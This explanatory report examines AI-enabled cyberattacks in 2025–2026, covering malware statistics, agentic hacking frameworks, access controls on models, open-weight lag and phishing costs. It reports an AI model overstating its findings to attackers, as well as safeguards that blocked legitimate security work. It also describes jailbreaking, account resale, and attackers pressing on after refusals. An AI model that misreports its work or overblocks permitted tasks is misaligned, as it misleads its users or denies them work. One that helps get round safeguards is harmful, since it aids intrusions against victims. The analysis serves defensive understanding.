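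*The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, covers 405 samples of malware that involved AI in some way. Only 12, or 3 percent, had been found on devices belonging to the company's customers. Most of the rest were researchers' demonstrations, files that companies had uploaded to test their own defenses, or ordinary malware with an AI company's name on it. Some of the demonstration ransomware directed payments to a Bitcoin address from which nobody can withdraw money.

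The 3 percent figure could be too high or too low. One of the 12 samples was in the collection only because criminals had distributed it alongside AI-themed bait, so its own code may have had nothing to do with AI. The data from customers' devices cover only December 2024 to June 2025, so they miss any sample written later. The share of samples is also a poor guide to the number of victims, since a single fake recipe app reached more than 50 organizations. An attacker who has an AI model operate ordinary tools may also leave no unusual file to collect.

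Another security company, Arctic Wolf, concluded from its samples that attackers now routinely use AI to write malware. It reported that 39 percent of the samples evaded every antivirus scanner that works by recognizing known files. This doesn't necessarily contradict Unit 42's findings, because Arctic Wolf was describing how people write malware, while Unit 42 was mostly looking at where it ends up. Later in 2026, Unit 42's senior director of threat intelligence, Andy Piazza, still didn't think organizations needed to redesign their defenses because of AI, though he thought the first signs of adoption were appearing.

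PromptLock shows how easily a malware sample can cause alarm. In August 2025 the antivirus company ESET announced it as the first known AI-powered ransomware. It was a research project at New York University, and nobody had used it in an attack.

Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who found WannaCry's kill switch, mentions PromptLock in his September 2026 MalwareTech article *Machine Speed is a lie* and argues that AI-automated attacks were "still extremely rare". Criminals had automated most of their work long before, as Slammer showed, and they could buy nearly any service they lacked for less than it would cost to build a substitute with AI. The main task people still did by hand was moving through a company's network after the first break-in. Hutchins thinks a simple script could do most of that too, and that attackers haven't bothered to write one because they already succeed often enough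 without it.

Hutchins also argues that faster attacks are not in themselves a sign of AI. The security company CrowdStrike had emphasized AI by citing the average time attackers need to get from the first computer to a second one, or to greater privileges, which fell to 29 minutes in 2025. But that time had been falling steadily since 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

He is one of the few people who have studied criminals' own servers and source code for more than a decade. But he gives no count of attacks, and he was describing what he could see shortly before things changed. He did qualify his claim, writing that most attackers were not adopting AI "at least not yet".

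### Signs of change

In November 2025, Anthropic published the first detailed account of a largely automated break-in campaign. The company said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model that September against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people chose the targets and approved a few important steps. The model's reports overstated its findings and sometimes included login details that did not work.

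Outsiders could not check much of this, because Anthropic didn't name the victims or publish the technical traces that investigators usually share. Hughes and colleagues cite a rebuttal that stressed how often the attacks failed, and they point out that the model ran widely available tools rather than inventing anything. Still, Anthropic could read the attackers' requests, so it was better placed than almost anyone to know that they used AI. The case is decent evidence that one well-funded state group had adopted AI, but it provides no evidence about ordinary criminals.

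The change in 2026 centers on ARTEX, an agentic framework, meaning software that lets an AI model plan and carry out a series of actions with other tools. It came out in July for organizations to test their own security, and the FBI says malicious use had begun by August. In a November alert reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), the bureau says criminals used ARTEX to steal personal information about roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another case, attackers who had compromised a backup service tried to sign in to the accounts of more than 2,250 of its customers. Some attackers gained privileged access in under three hours.

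On November 24 the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks on organizations in several sectors since September (Alexander Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency described the frameworks used in the attacks as fast, thorough, cheap and persistent, but added that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that later tools might be stealthier.

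The NCSC described this as an uplift in capability, but also as no new capability for a typical attacker. It probably meant that attackers can do the same things as before, but to many more targets and at lower cost. That fits the agency's view in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change what attackers want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient.

One attack may already be an exception to the rule about known weaknesses. The OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks and Military Integration Raise Security Concerns in Europe* (2026) reports that a known crime group used AI to find a new software flaw and write an exploit for it, and that defenders stopped the attack before it did widespread damage. An AI system wrote the May entry from news coverage, so it is weak evidence by itself, but a few more cases like it would make Easterly's prediction look too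 modest.

The most prominent victim so far is the European Commission, which noticed an attack on October 22. It was the first attack with an AI tool that the EU had reported (Deccan Chronicle, *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms*, 2026). The incident reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation for more than ten days (Alexander Martin, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, 2026). Some of that disruption came from the Commission taking several services offline as a precaution. By mid-November, investigators had found no broad breach of staff data and knew of no ransom demand.

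Companies in Japan have to report breaches of personal data to a government commission within three to five days of discovering them. *Double Trouble* (2026), by the staff of Nippon.com, gives fewer than 200 incidents a month from April to June and 830 in the first 16 days of October. The October rate is about 52 a day, roughly eight times the spring rate.

One attack can produce many reports, however, because each company that uses a breached cloud service may have to file its own. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes an attack on November 13 that affected about 2,200 companies through one provider. If all of them filed reports, that attack alone would produce more than the 2,094 reports the commission had received from April 1 through October 16. The article also cites a private research firm that counted only 237 breach cases in November. Of those, 52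 were at cloud service providers, up from fewer than ten a month until the summer. The firm and the commission probably count differently, so the lower number doesn't mean the surge had ended.

Nippon.com reports only a general belief that AI tools helped with many of the breaches, and gives no number. The monthly total had also passed 200 in July and kept growing, so breaches were rising before the increase the NCSC described. Breaches almost certainly increased, and AI is a plausible reason, but the Japanese figures can't establish the cause.

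On December 5 the FBI widened its warning from ARTEX to this whole class of tools. It said attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure, including government and law enforcement, since at least October (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). A few days earlier, CISA had reported responding to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools. The FBI now describes a shift to "largely automated cyberattacks" (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). The FBI named no victims and did not say how many incidents there had been.

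### How both can be right

Much of the disagreement disappears when one looks at the dates.

| Evidence | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 42 | December 2024 to June 2025 | Malware on its customers' devices |
| Anthropic | September 2025 | One state group that used its model |
| Hughes and colleagues | November 2022 to July 10, 2026 | Open criminal forums |
| Hutchins | Up to September 2026 | Attackers he was able to observe |
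| FBI | Since August 2026 | Mainly attackers who used ARTEX |
| NCSC | Since September 2026 | Incidents known to the agency |

The Cambridge data end in the month ARTEX appeared, and Unit 42's endpoint data end more than a year earlier, so neither dataset could have included the attacks that the FBI and the NCSC describe. Anyone who used either study in the autumn to judge the threat at that time would have made the same mistake as a forecaster who dismissed ransomware in 2006 because criminals had ignored it for ten years.

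Hutchins's claim is harder to explain by timing, since he wrote in the month when the NCSC says the rise began. But a type of attack can become much more common and still be rare. Suppose AI ran 1 in 1,000 intrusions in August and 1 in 100 in November, with the total unchanged. The NCSC would be right to report a marked rise, and 99 percent of November's intrusions would still not have involved AI.

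The sources also cover different attackers. Forum members are mostly small-time criminals, Anthropic caught a state group, and the FBI says that both criminals and state groups use ARTEX. The sources still conflict on how much AI helps beginners. The FBI says ARTEX allows people with minimal technical expertise to carry out complex attacks on many targets at once, while Hughes and colleagues found that beginners gained little from AI. Either the tools improved a great deal after July, or the FBI is describing what novices could do with them more than what novices have done. The Cambridge team could help settle this by extending its data again, because if beginners are succeeding, the forums should by now be full of guides, paid services and boasts.

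It is also hard to tell whether an attacker used AI. An AI company can see it in a user's requests, as Anthropic did, but not when the attacker runs an open-weight model on their own hardware. Investigators can recognize ARTEX by the traces it leaves, some of which the FBI has published. An attacker who used AI only to write an email or choose among targets would leave no traces as distinctive. Counts of AI-enabled attacks therefore miss many cases and overrepresent tools that leave recognizable traces.

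Other errors can exaggerate the threat. Once agencies publish the traces a program leaves, investigators look for them and find cases they would previously have recorded as ordinary break-ins, so part of any increase comes from better recognition. People may also suspect AI where there was no attack. The warning of December 5 followed several weeks of technology outages in the United States, most of which officials attributed to technical faults. And as MalwareTech complains, any attack that involves even a little AI makes headlines, while ordinary phishing does not.

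Agencies have interests too. When the NCSC's chief executive warned on November 3 of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, the agency was also presenting £130 million of new AI defense projects. Alexander Martin noted in the same article that experts had not yet seen an increase in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities. Three weeks later, the NCSC described a rise that had begun in September. The agency may have been describing two different things, or reports may have taken a while to reach it, but in either case the evidence was only weeks old.

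Even so, the rise is probably real. Agencies in Britain and the United States reported it separately, the European Commission had no obvious reason to invent an embarrassing attack on itself, and breach reports rose in Japan, where the count doesn't depend on anyone identifying AI use. The size of the rise is much harder to estimate.

### What nobody has counted

The autumn reports are almost entirely about the number of attackers and attempts, with very little on success rates or damage. Their numbers are also rough. JC Post's reprint of the FBI alert mentions more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels visible to researchers on the open internet in early November, and ThreatRoundup cites a later count of 8,427 over several months. Some panels belong to researchers and security testers, and other panels are hidden from view. A count of installations, like a count of malware samples, doesn't measure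 how many victims there were.

No agency has published a success rate. The example in the FBI's alert gives the number of attempted sign-ins, 2,250, but not how many worked. A tool that makes attempts nearly effortless could increase attacks enormously and break-ins much less, just as spam increased messages far more than sales.

Nobody has a total for the damage either. The Japanese breaches since April exposed 260 million personal records, more than twice the country's population, which means many people must appear more than once. The financial losses are unknown, and criminals may never profit from many of the records. The European Commission has not published an estimate of what ten days without normal payroll and leave systems cost it.

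The harm that AI added would be the hardest number to find. A country might have 1,000 break-ins a month, 10 of them with AI. If many of the attackers then switched to AI tools and a few newcomers joined them, there might be 1,100 break-ins, 220 of them with AI. AI-enabled attacks would have increased 22-fold, but total break-ins by only 10 percent. The FBI's complaint totals for 2026 and insurers' payments might show whether losses rose. Working out AI's share of the increase would also require an estimate of how many AI-enabled attacks the same people would have carried out without AI.

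## Can access to AI models be controlled the way app stores control phone software?

Nobody knows how much harm AI has added, but AI companies and governments are already trying to limit who can use the most capable models. One precedent is Apple's control over iPhone software, which probably did a lot to prevent the predicted phone worm epidemic. But Apple controls the victim's device, while an AI company controls only one of the attacker's tools. Apple can block every program it hasn't approved, so an attacker needs a rare exploit to get in. Someone whom Anthropic turns away can try another company, download an open-weight model or work without AI, and the victim is as exposed as before.

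| | iPhone and Android software | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Single channel | An ordinary iPhone runs only software that Apple has approved; Android is looser | Several companies sell access to capable models, and anyone can download others |
| Verified identity | Apple ties each certificate to a registered developer, and Google is starting to | Companies mostly verify people who want fewer restrictions |
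| Power to revoke | Apple and Google can delete an app from people's phones | A company can close an account but can't recall a model that people have downloaded |
| Substitutes | An expensive exploit, or a phone with weaker protection | Open-weight models that are some months behind the best closed ones |

The quality of the substitutes matters most. Suppose five AI companies each turn away a certain criminal 90 percent of the time, independently of one another. The chance that at least one of them fails to do so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. If there is also a model that anyone can download, the chance that the criminal gets some model is 100 percent. The five companies then deny the criminal only the difference in quality:

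uplift denied = uplift from the best restricted model − uplift from the best substitute

The difference is about zero for someone translating a phishing email, but it could be large for someone trying to find an unknown flaw in a web browser.

### Hacking tools that got out

People argued about access to hacking tools long before AI. In April 1995, Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that scanned computers on a network for known weaknesses. One newspaper compared this to mailing automatic rifles to 5,000 random addresses, and Farmer lost his job at the computer maker Silicon Graphics over the release.

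No wave of break-ins followed, even though many websites were vulnerable. Farmer surveyed about 1,700 prominent ones in late 1996, including those of banks and newspapers, and found serious weaknesses in roughly 60 percent. Anyone could download a program to find such weaknesses, but few people had a good reason to use it to attack, because there was not yet much money to steal online.

SATAN only found weaknesses, but Metasploit, which HD Moore released in 2003, included working exploits for them. Critics feared it would let unskilled people break into computers. It became a standard tool for testing security, and criminals and spies also used it. In 2011 the security analyst Josh Corman proposed "HD Moore's Law", which holds that a casual attacker's power grows at the same rate as Metasploit's.

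It is hard to say how many attacks Metasploit added, because exploits for many of the same weaknesses were already circulating. Skilled attackers had always had access to exploits. Metasploit gave free ones to beginners who had lacked them, but those beginners still had to work out how to make money from a break-in. Hughes and colleagues note that beginners in the 1990s were already using other people's tools without understanding them.

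Cobalt Strike is the closest precedent for a restricted AI model, because its seller vets the buyers. Security teams have used it since 2012 to imitate an intruder inside a network. People worried that real intruders would get it, and unlicensed copies did become common in ransomware attacks. In 2023 a US court allowed Microsoft and Fortra, the company that owns Cobalt Strike, to disrupt the servers behind these copies. Two years later Fortra reported that the number of unauthorized copies it saw in use had fallen by 80 percent.

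Persistent pressure can evidently work even after a tool has leaked, as it did against spammers' merchant accounts. But some attackers had switched to free alternatives, so the number of attacks probably fell by much less than 80 percent. These attackers wanted to attack, and vetting made the tool harder to get for a time but did not keep it scarce.

Restricted access to EternalBlue, the National Security Agency exploit behind WannaCry, did prevent widespread attacks until the exploit leaked. The agency had reportedly used it for more than five years, and there was no epidemic in that time, although criminals and hostile states had presumably wanted something like it all along. After it leaked on April 14, 2017, researchers warned that someone would build a worm around it, and WannaCry began spreading 28 days after the leak. Nobody could take the exploit back once it was public.

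Keeping a tool away from attackers therefore matters most when it is much better than what they have and they already have a reason to use it. An AI model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software is like EternalBlue in this respect. A model that runs ordinary tools against known weaknesses, as in most of the attacks reported in the autumn of 2026, is more like Metasploit, and restricting it achieves less. Closed AI models are easier to control than any of these four tools because customers use them on the company's servers and never receive a copy. The company can cut off an attacker at any time, unless somebody steals the model.

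### Refusals and account bans

The most common controls are refusals, in which a model declines a harmful request, and bans on accounts that the company catches misusing it.

The best evidence that these safeguards have some effect comes from the criminal forums that Hughes and colleagues studied. Forum users at first got mainstream chatbots to ignore their restrictions, but from late 2024 they complained that working methods were hard to find and usually lasted a week at most. Many turned to open-weight models for that reason, although these were slower and generally much less useful. By 2026 attempts to get around the restrictions had become more elaborate, which the researchers took as a sign that the companies were fairly successful. They conclude that safeguards add enough friction and cost to keep some kinds of abuse from growing, but "do not and cannot deter motivated attackers".

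Low use doesn't show that the safeguards worked, because beginners got little out of AI in any case. The complaints are more convincing evidence because they were about the restrictions themselves.

Hughes and colleagues also point to a trade in fake nude images of real people. In 2023 one seller on the forums charged about $1 per picture, which suggests that buyers couldn't easily get mainstream tools to make them. In early 2026 the image generator in the Grok chatbot began making sexualized images of real people with few restrictions, and the public outcry included calls to ban X, the social network where the generator was available. Safeguards in a popular product clearly affect what ordinary people do with it. The effect on hacking is probably smaller, since a break-in, unlike a picture, takes more than one request. The researchers suggest tracking such sellers' prices over time. The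 prices should rise if safeguards are getting better. Nobody seems to have published a price series like this for hacking.

Safeguards work best against the people who gain least from AI. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS after Anthropic's announcement in April 2026, argues that moderately skilled groups benefit most, because they know enough to spot a model's mistakes but previously lacked the resources to work quickly and at scale. These groups are also more likely than beginners to be able to run an open-weight model. CSIS describes a single operator who breached nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026. The operator used Claude Code and ChatGPT but personally directed every stage, and continued the attack after Claude initially refused to help.

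### Withholding a model

In April 2026 Anthropic went further, saying it had no plans to make its model Claude Mythos Preview generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software.

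The purpose was to give defenders a head start. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in June that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and that the project was adding about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. By then, checking, reporting and repairing the flaws took longer than finding them. The number of flaws found is a poor measure of the head start, because any that haven't been repaired will still be there when attackers get a similar model.

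Anthropic also had to choose who would get the head start. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organizations had spent two months lobbying the company for access, and that OpenAI was vetting security researchers for its own less restricted models. By June, Anthropic had given access to more than 200 companies and governments. It expected that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would eventually need such capabilities, so at best roughly one in a thousand of those had them. Many people without access still benefit, because a repair by Apple or Microsoft protects everyone who installs it. But the arrangement leaves out organizations that write their own software and aren't important enough to be given access.

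It is hard to tell what the restriction prevented. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, both in April. GPT-5.5 was publicly available by June, so attackers who wanted a model of roughly that kind had to deal with OpenAI's refusals and account checks, but not with a closed list of partners.

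### Identity checks

Since October 6, 2026, Anthropic has offered security professionals three levels of access to models with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the conditions:

- Defense Access covers work such as analyzing malware and responding to break-ins. Individuals can apply with a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie.
- Red Team Access covers authorized attacks on a client's or employer's own systems. Only organizations can apply, with evidence such as an accreditation or past reports, and at most 75 people in each can use it.
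- Specialized Access covers tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. The limit is 25 people, and Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government.

Anthropic generally keeps records of what these users do and can withdraw access at its discretion. Applicants have to explain what they want the tool for as well as who they are, which goes well beyond Google's registration of Android developers. Like Google's rule, this requirement makes it harder for a banned user to return under a new name.

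The main limitation is that attackers don't have to apply. An applicant who fails the checks can still use the generally available models, so the program controls only who gets the less restricted versions. According to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*, Anthropic may also ask ordinary consumers for identification, but the policy doesn't cover business customers or those who connect their own software to its models.

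A criminal could also steal a verified user's access, much as others obtained unlicensed copies of Cobalt Strike. Anthropic requires members to use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) and to replace their software's digital keys at least every seven days. A stolen key should stop working within a week, whereas an unlicensed copy of a program can run for years.

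### The June 2026 suspension

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including access for its own foreign employees. Anthropic had just released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards so cautious that they also blocked some legitimate security work. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said that it had to disable both models for all customers to comply. Access returned on July 1.

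A government order made a company withdraw its models from hundreds of millions of people almost at once. Nothing similar was possible with EternalBlue, and it wouldn't be possible with an open-weight model. But the order also took the models away from defenders, and every other company's models stayed available.

Anthropic believed that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said that the flaws found in the demonstration it reviewed were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. If that is correct, the suspension kept almost nothing from attackers. But Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion. The government had also given the company only verbal evidence and no specific details, so outsiders can't judge how serious the problem was.

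In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to establish their users' nationality. Such checks would let a company comply with a similar order without cutting off everyone. They would do little to identify attackers, because they would mostly flag law-abiding foreigners and would miss American criminals.

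### Open models and resold accounts

The strongest evidence against relying on these controls comes from the attacks of autumn 2026. Alexander Martin reported that the NCSC attributed the attackers' low costs largely to the wide availability of agentic frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API is the connection through which a customer's software uses a model. A reseller sells other people access to that connection, so the AI company may know who opened the account but not who is using it.

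Hughes and colleagues found an active trade in chatbot accounts on the criminal forums, and requests for help evading bans. Some buyers only wanted a cheaper premium account because they kept reaching their usage limits. In 2026 the researchers also saw more sellers charging for Claude access that didn't exist. The risk of being cheated probably deters some buyers, but it isn't a result of AI companies' controls.

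Resale weakens a company's control, but the company can still see what an account is doing and close it, which forces the reseller to find another. Spammers needed days or weeks to replace a merchant account. If an AI account takes minutes to replace, bans will achieve much less, so identity checks on ordinary accounts could matter more than checks on security professionals.

Closing someone's account doesn't stop them from using an open-weight model they have already downloaded. In June 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model called GLM-5.2. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, assessed it and found that its safeguards allowed help with developing exploits.

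Governments have so far done little to control access to open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that the White House's voluntary framework, which reviews certain closed models for cyber risk, does not yet cover open ones. The article also gives the case for leaving open models alone. Hugging Face, which hosts them, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI, and its chief executive argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic replied that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both are probably right about the cases they have in mind. A company with strong engineers can quickly use an open model to defend itself, but most ransomware victims lack such engineers.

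### How many months a restriction buys

If open-weight models eventually match the restricted ones, restricting access only delays the spread of their capabilities. Researchers measure this delay by testing an open-weight model, finding a closed model that did about as well, and counting the months between them. AISI found that GLM-5.2 did about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, which puts it four months behind. In longer exercises on simulated networks, it only matched Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a lag of seven months. The seven-month figure is probably the better guide because the longer exercises are more like a real break-in.

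CAISI's tests also showed GLM-5.2 performing level with Opus 4.6. The research group Epoch AI tested GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, and published the result in *Open-weight models* on October 16. It also tracks the general lag across many kinds of tasks.

| Source | Open-weight models | What the tests measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Models released in 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
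| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best models since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |

By AISI's measure, open models' lag behind the frontier has shrunk since 2025. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* noted that open models are also much cheaper to run. But test results may overstate their abilities. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of roughly four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen. A real victim's network is more like a private test, so four to ten months is a reasonable range for the lag.

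For Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, that range runs from early August 2026 to early February 2027. Anthropic's estimate, made in June, was a little later. It expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards against misuse.

An open model might take longer than the usual lag to match Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 caught up with closed models from before the jump that AISI saw in April, and an open model has to make up that jump too. Epoch AI's result doesn't settle the matter, because six to seven months before its publication date is mid-March to mid-April, so GLM-5.3 could be just short of Mythos Preview's level or roughly at it.

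In other ways the estimate is too generous, because attackers need only one way in:

time bought = the shortest of (time until an open-weight equivalent, time until a rival offers one with weaker controls, time until a leak or illegal resale)

Restricting access to a model therefore works, at most, until open-weight models catch up. A single stolen copy of Mythos Preview would have ended the restriction early, just as one leak ended the secrecy around EternalBlue.

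Software makers can repair many flaws in half a year, but that has never been long enough for everyone to install the repairs. Slammer's victims had six months to install the patch. The head start mainly helps organizations that patch quickly, and it can make things worse for the others, because a published patch shows attackers roughly where the flaw was.

Companies can repeat the restriction with each new model. That would keep attackers about half a year behind the best available tools, but the attackers' tools would still improve as fast as everyone else's. The next lag may already have begun. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC announced on December 1, 2026 that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking exercise AISI had built, which had no deliberately planted flaw. If the lag stays between four and ten months, open-weight models should be able to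 solve it between April and October 2027.

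## Do the costs that limited earlier attackers still limit attackers who use AI?

Restrictions on AI models mostly delay attackers from getting a capable model, so it matters what they will be able to do more easily once they have one. Earlier attackers faced filters that stopped bulk messages, a shortage of skilled intruders, and patches for the flaws they needed. AI weakens each of these limits to some degree, but it does much less to help a thief turn access into money.

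### A personal email for three cents

The spammer's break-even calculation also works for phishing if one counts clicks instead of sales:

cost per click = cost per email / (share delivered × share of recipients who click)

The best figures come from *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), a field experiment in which 7,741 employees of a German university received phishing emails as part of its security training. For about 3,300 of them, a program searched the web for the employee's email address, and AI models then wrote a short profile, picked a plausible sender and composed the email. These were fairly small open models that ran on the team's own hardware. A researcher with phishing expertise also wrote 100 emails by hand, spending seven minutes on each. Everyone else got a generic email.

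The table combines the team's click rates and costs with three outside figures: the 2008 market price for sending bulk email, the share of Storm's pharmacy spam that Gmail let through that year, and an assumed wage of $20 an hour for the person writing by hand.

| Type of email | Cost per email | Share delivered | Recipients who click | Cost per click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, no filter | $0.00008 | All | 4.1% | $0.002 |
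| Generic, with a good filter | $0.00008 | 1 in 15,000 | 4.1% | About $29 |
| Personalized by AI | $0.03 | All | 10.0% | $0.30 |
| Personalized by hand | $2.33 | All | 24.2% | About $9.60 |

Without filters, phishers would have no reason to personalize emails, because a click from generic email would cost about 150 times less. Filters give them a reason. Phishers used to get around filters by paying someone to write each email. AI now does this for about a thirtieth of the cost per click, even though its emails fooled far fewer people than the researcher's did. If one click in 50 leads to a theft, a thief needs to take about $480 per theft to break even when the emails are written by hand, but only $15 with AI, which makes most people with a bank account worth targeting.

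The table overstates how many of a phisher's emails would arrive, because the university had set its spam filter to let the training emails through. But even if a filter stopped nine in ten of the AI's emails, each click would still cost the phisher only $3.

Personalization probably helped less than the headline result suggests. A press release, BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, says it multiplied the click rate by 2.4, and the paper says by 2.74. But most people who got a generic email had no public information online, and they seem to have been harder to fool. Among roughly 600 people who did have some, about 6 percent clicked on a generic email, so personalization raised the rate by a factor of about 1.7. That estimate rests on a few dozen clicks. A real attack might do better, because the university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming and a criminal could use better models.

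The result was more alarming in a smaller experiment, reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026), where 54 percent of recipients clicked on fully AI-written emails. The rate was the same for emails by human experts and 12 percent for ordinary scam emails. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that in modeling published in 2022, AI matched human experts only under optimistic assumptions about its abilities. But the smaller experiment had only 101 participants for four kinds of email, so chance could have moved each rate by 20 percentage points. The university experiment, in which the human expert clearly did better than AI, is a better guide.

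Adding more personal detail to phishing emails doesn't seem to help much. Across 1,436 ratings of AI-written emails in *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), the most personalized emails scored only 7.6 points higher than the least personalized on a 100-point scale of convincingness. At the university, the employees with the most public information were about half as likely to click as the others. Czybik and colleagues found that the models wrote vaguer emails when given richer profiles. People with a large public presence may also be warier.

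An earlier version of the 101-person study, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), compares a phisher's hourly profit with an ordinary wage. In its calculations, generic phishing never paid better than a job, expert phishing by hand did so only under favorable assumptions, and fully automated AI phishing was always the most profitable method. The conversion rates it uses, from industries such as real estate and food, seem to describe ordinary customers rather than fraud victims, so the ranking of the methods is more believable than the profit amounts.

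Phishers appear to be adopting AI. In its *Phishing Trends Report*, Hoxhunt, which sells phishing training, classed 1 to 4 percent of reported threats as AI-generated for most of 2025, then 56 percent in December and 40 percent in January 2026. A jump this sudden may come from a few large campaigns.

### What a filter can still see

Well-written emails lack the clues that word-based filters depended on. When Czybik and colleagues tested 3,949 emails against the university's commercial filter and threat detection system, it flagged one. However, the emails came from a small set of invented senders, and the team concluded that the system could have used their names as a reliable signal to catch the campaign.

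The blacklists, authentication and user reports that helped against spam don't depend on wording either, and a filter can also check how old the sender's domain is. An attacker can avoid these checks by changing domains, but has to pay for each new one. If a domain costs $1 and filters block it after 20 emails, each email costs 5 cents more, and the cost of a click rises from 30 cents to 80 cents. If filters block the domain after two emails, a click costs $5.30. So filters can still make AI phishing expensive, but only by recognizing senders and links quickly, which favors the large providers even more than before.

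Even when someone clicks a phishing link, the attacker may not get into the account. Multi-factor authentication can stop an attacker who has only a stolen password, and a passkey is a login tied to the real website, so a fake site can't capture it. These defenses work equally well however well the phishing message is written, but many organizations don't have them. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, cite a British government survey in which only 40 percent of businesses had adopted two-factor authentication.

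### The price of a break-in

Breaking into a company's network takes much more skill than writing an email. Murphy and Stone argue that the number of trained people, not the number of vulnerable companies, limited attacks before AI. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that attacks tailored to one victim used to be worthwhile only against valuable targets. Software that can try to break into thousands of networks at little cost may be profitable even if it usually fails.

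AISI's tests show how much of this labor AI can replace. In April 2026, AISI had Mythos Preview attack The Last Ones, a simulated company network. A full takeover required 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. The model took over the network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The network was deliberately vulnerable and had no security software or active defenders.

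Marcus Hutchins estimated in MalwareTech that each attempt would cost a criminal $2,500 to $12,500. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes, and the cost depends on how many of them the model writes, since writing costs more than reading. At three successes in ten attempts, that is roughly $8,000 to $42,000 per success. Even the lower figure is $400 for each hour the work would take a person, and Hutchins concluded that an attacker could easily hire several people for the same money.

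His conclusion was right for the April test, but AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview in May. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version took over the same network in 6 of 10 attempts. If the budget and prices hadn't changed, that would halve the cost per success.

Some people still thought the reaction to Mythos was excessive. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes their argument that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos on a range of hacking benchmarks. This is a good reason not to treat Mythos as unique, but if two companies had models this capable, these abilities were more widespread than Anthropic's announcement suggested.

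AISI then built a harder network called Zero Energy, modeled on a company that does sensitive commercial research. It had stronger security controls and no planted route to a takeover. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that these two OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The successful models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, original research that AISI had not seen in its earlier simulated networks.

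| Test | Model | Successful runs | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, April 2026 | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | $8,000 to $42,000 (Hutchins) |
| The Last Ones, May 2026 | Newer Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | About $4,200 to $20,800 (same method) |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | $429 (AISI, median) |
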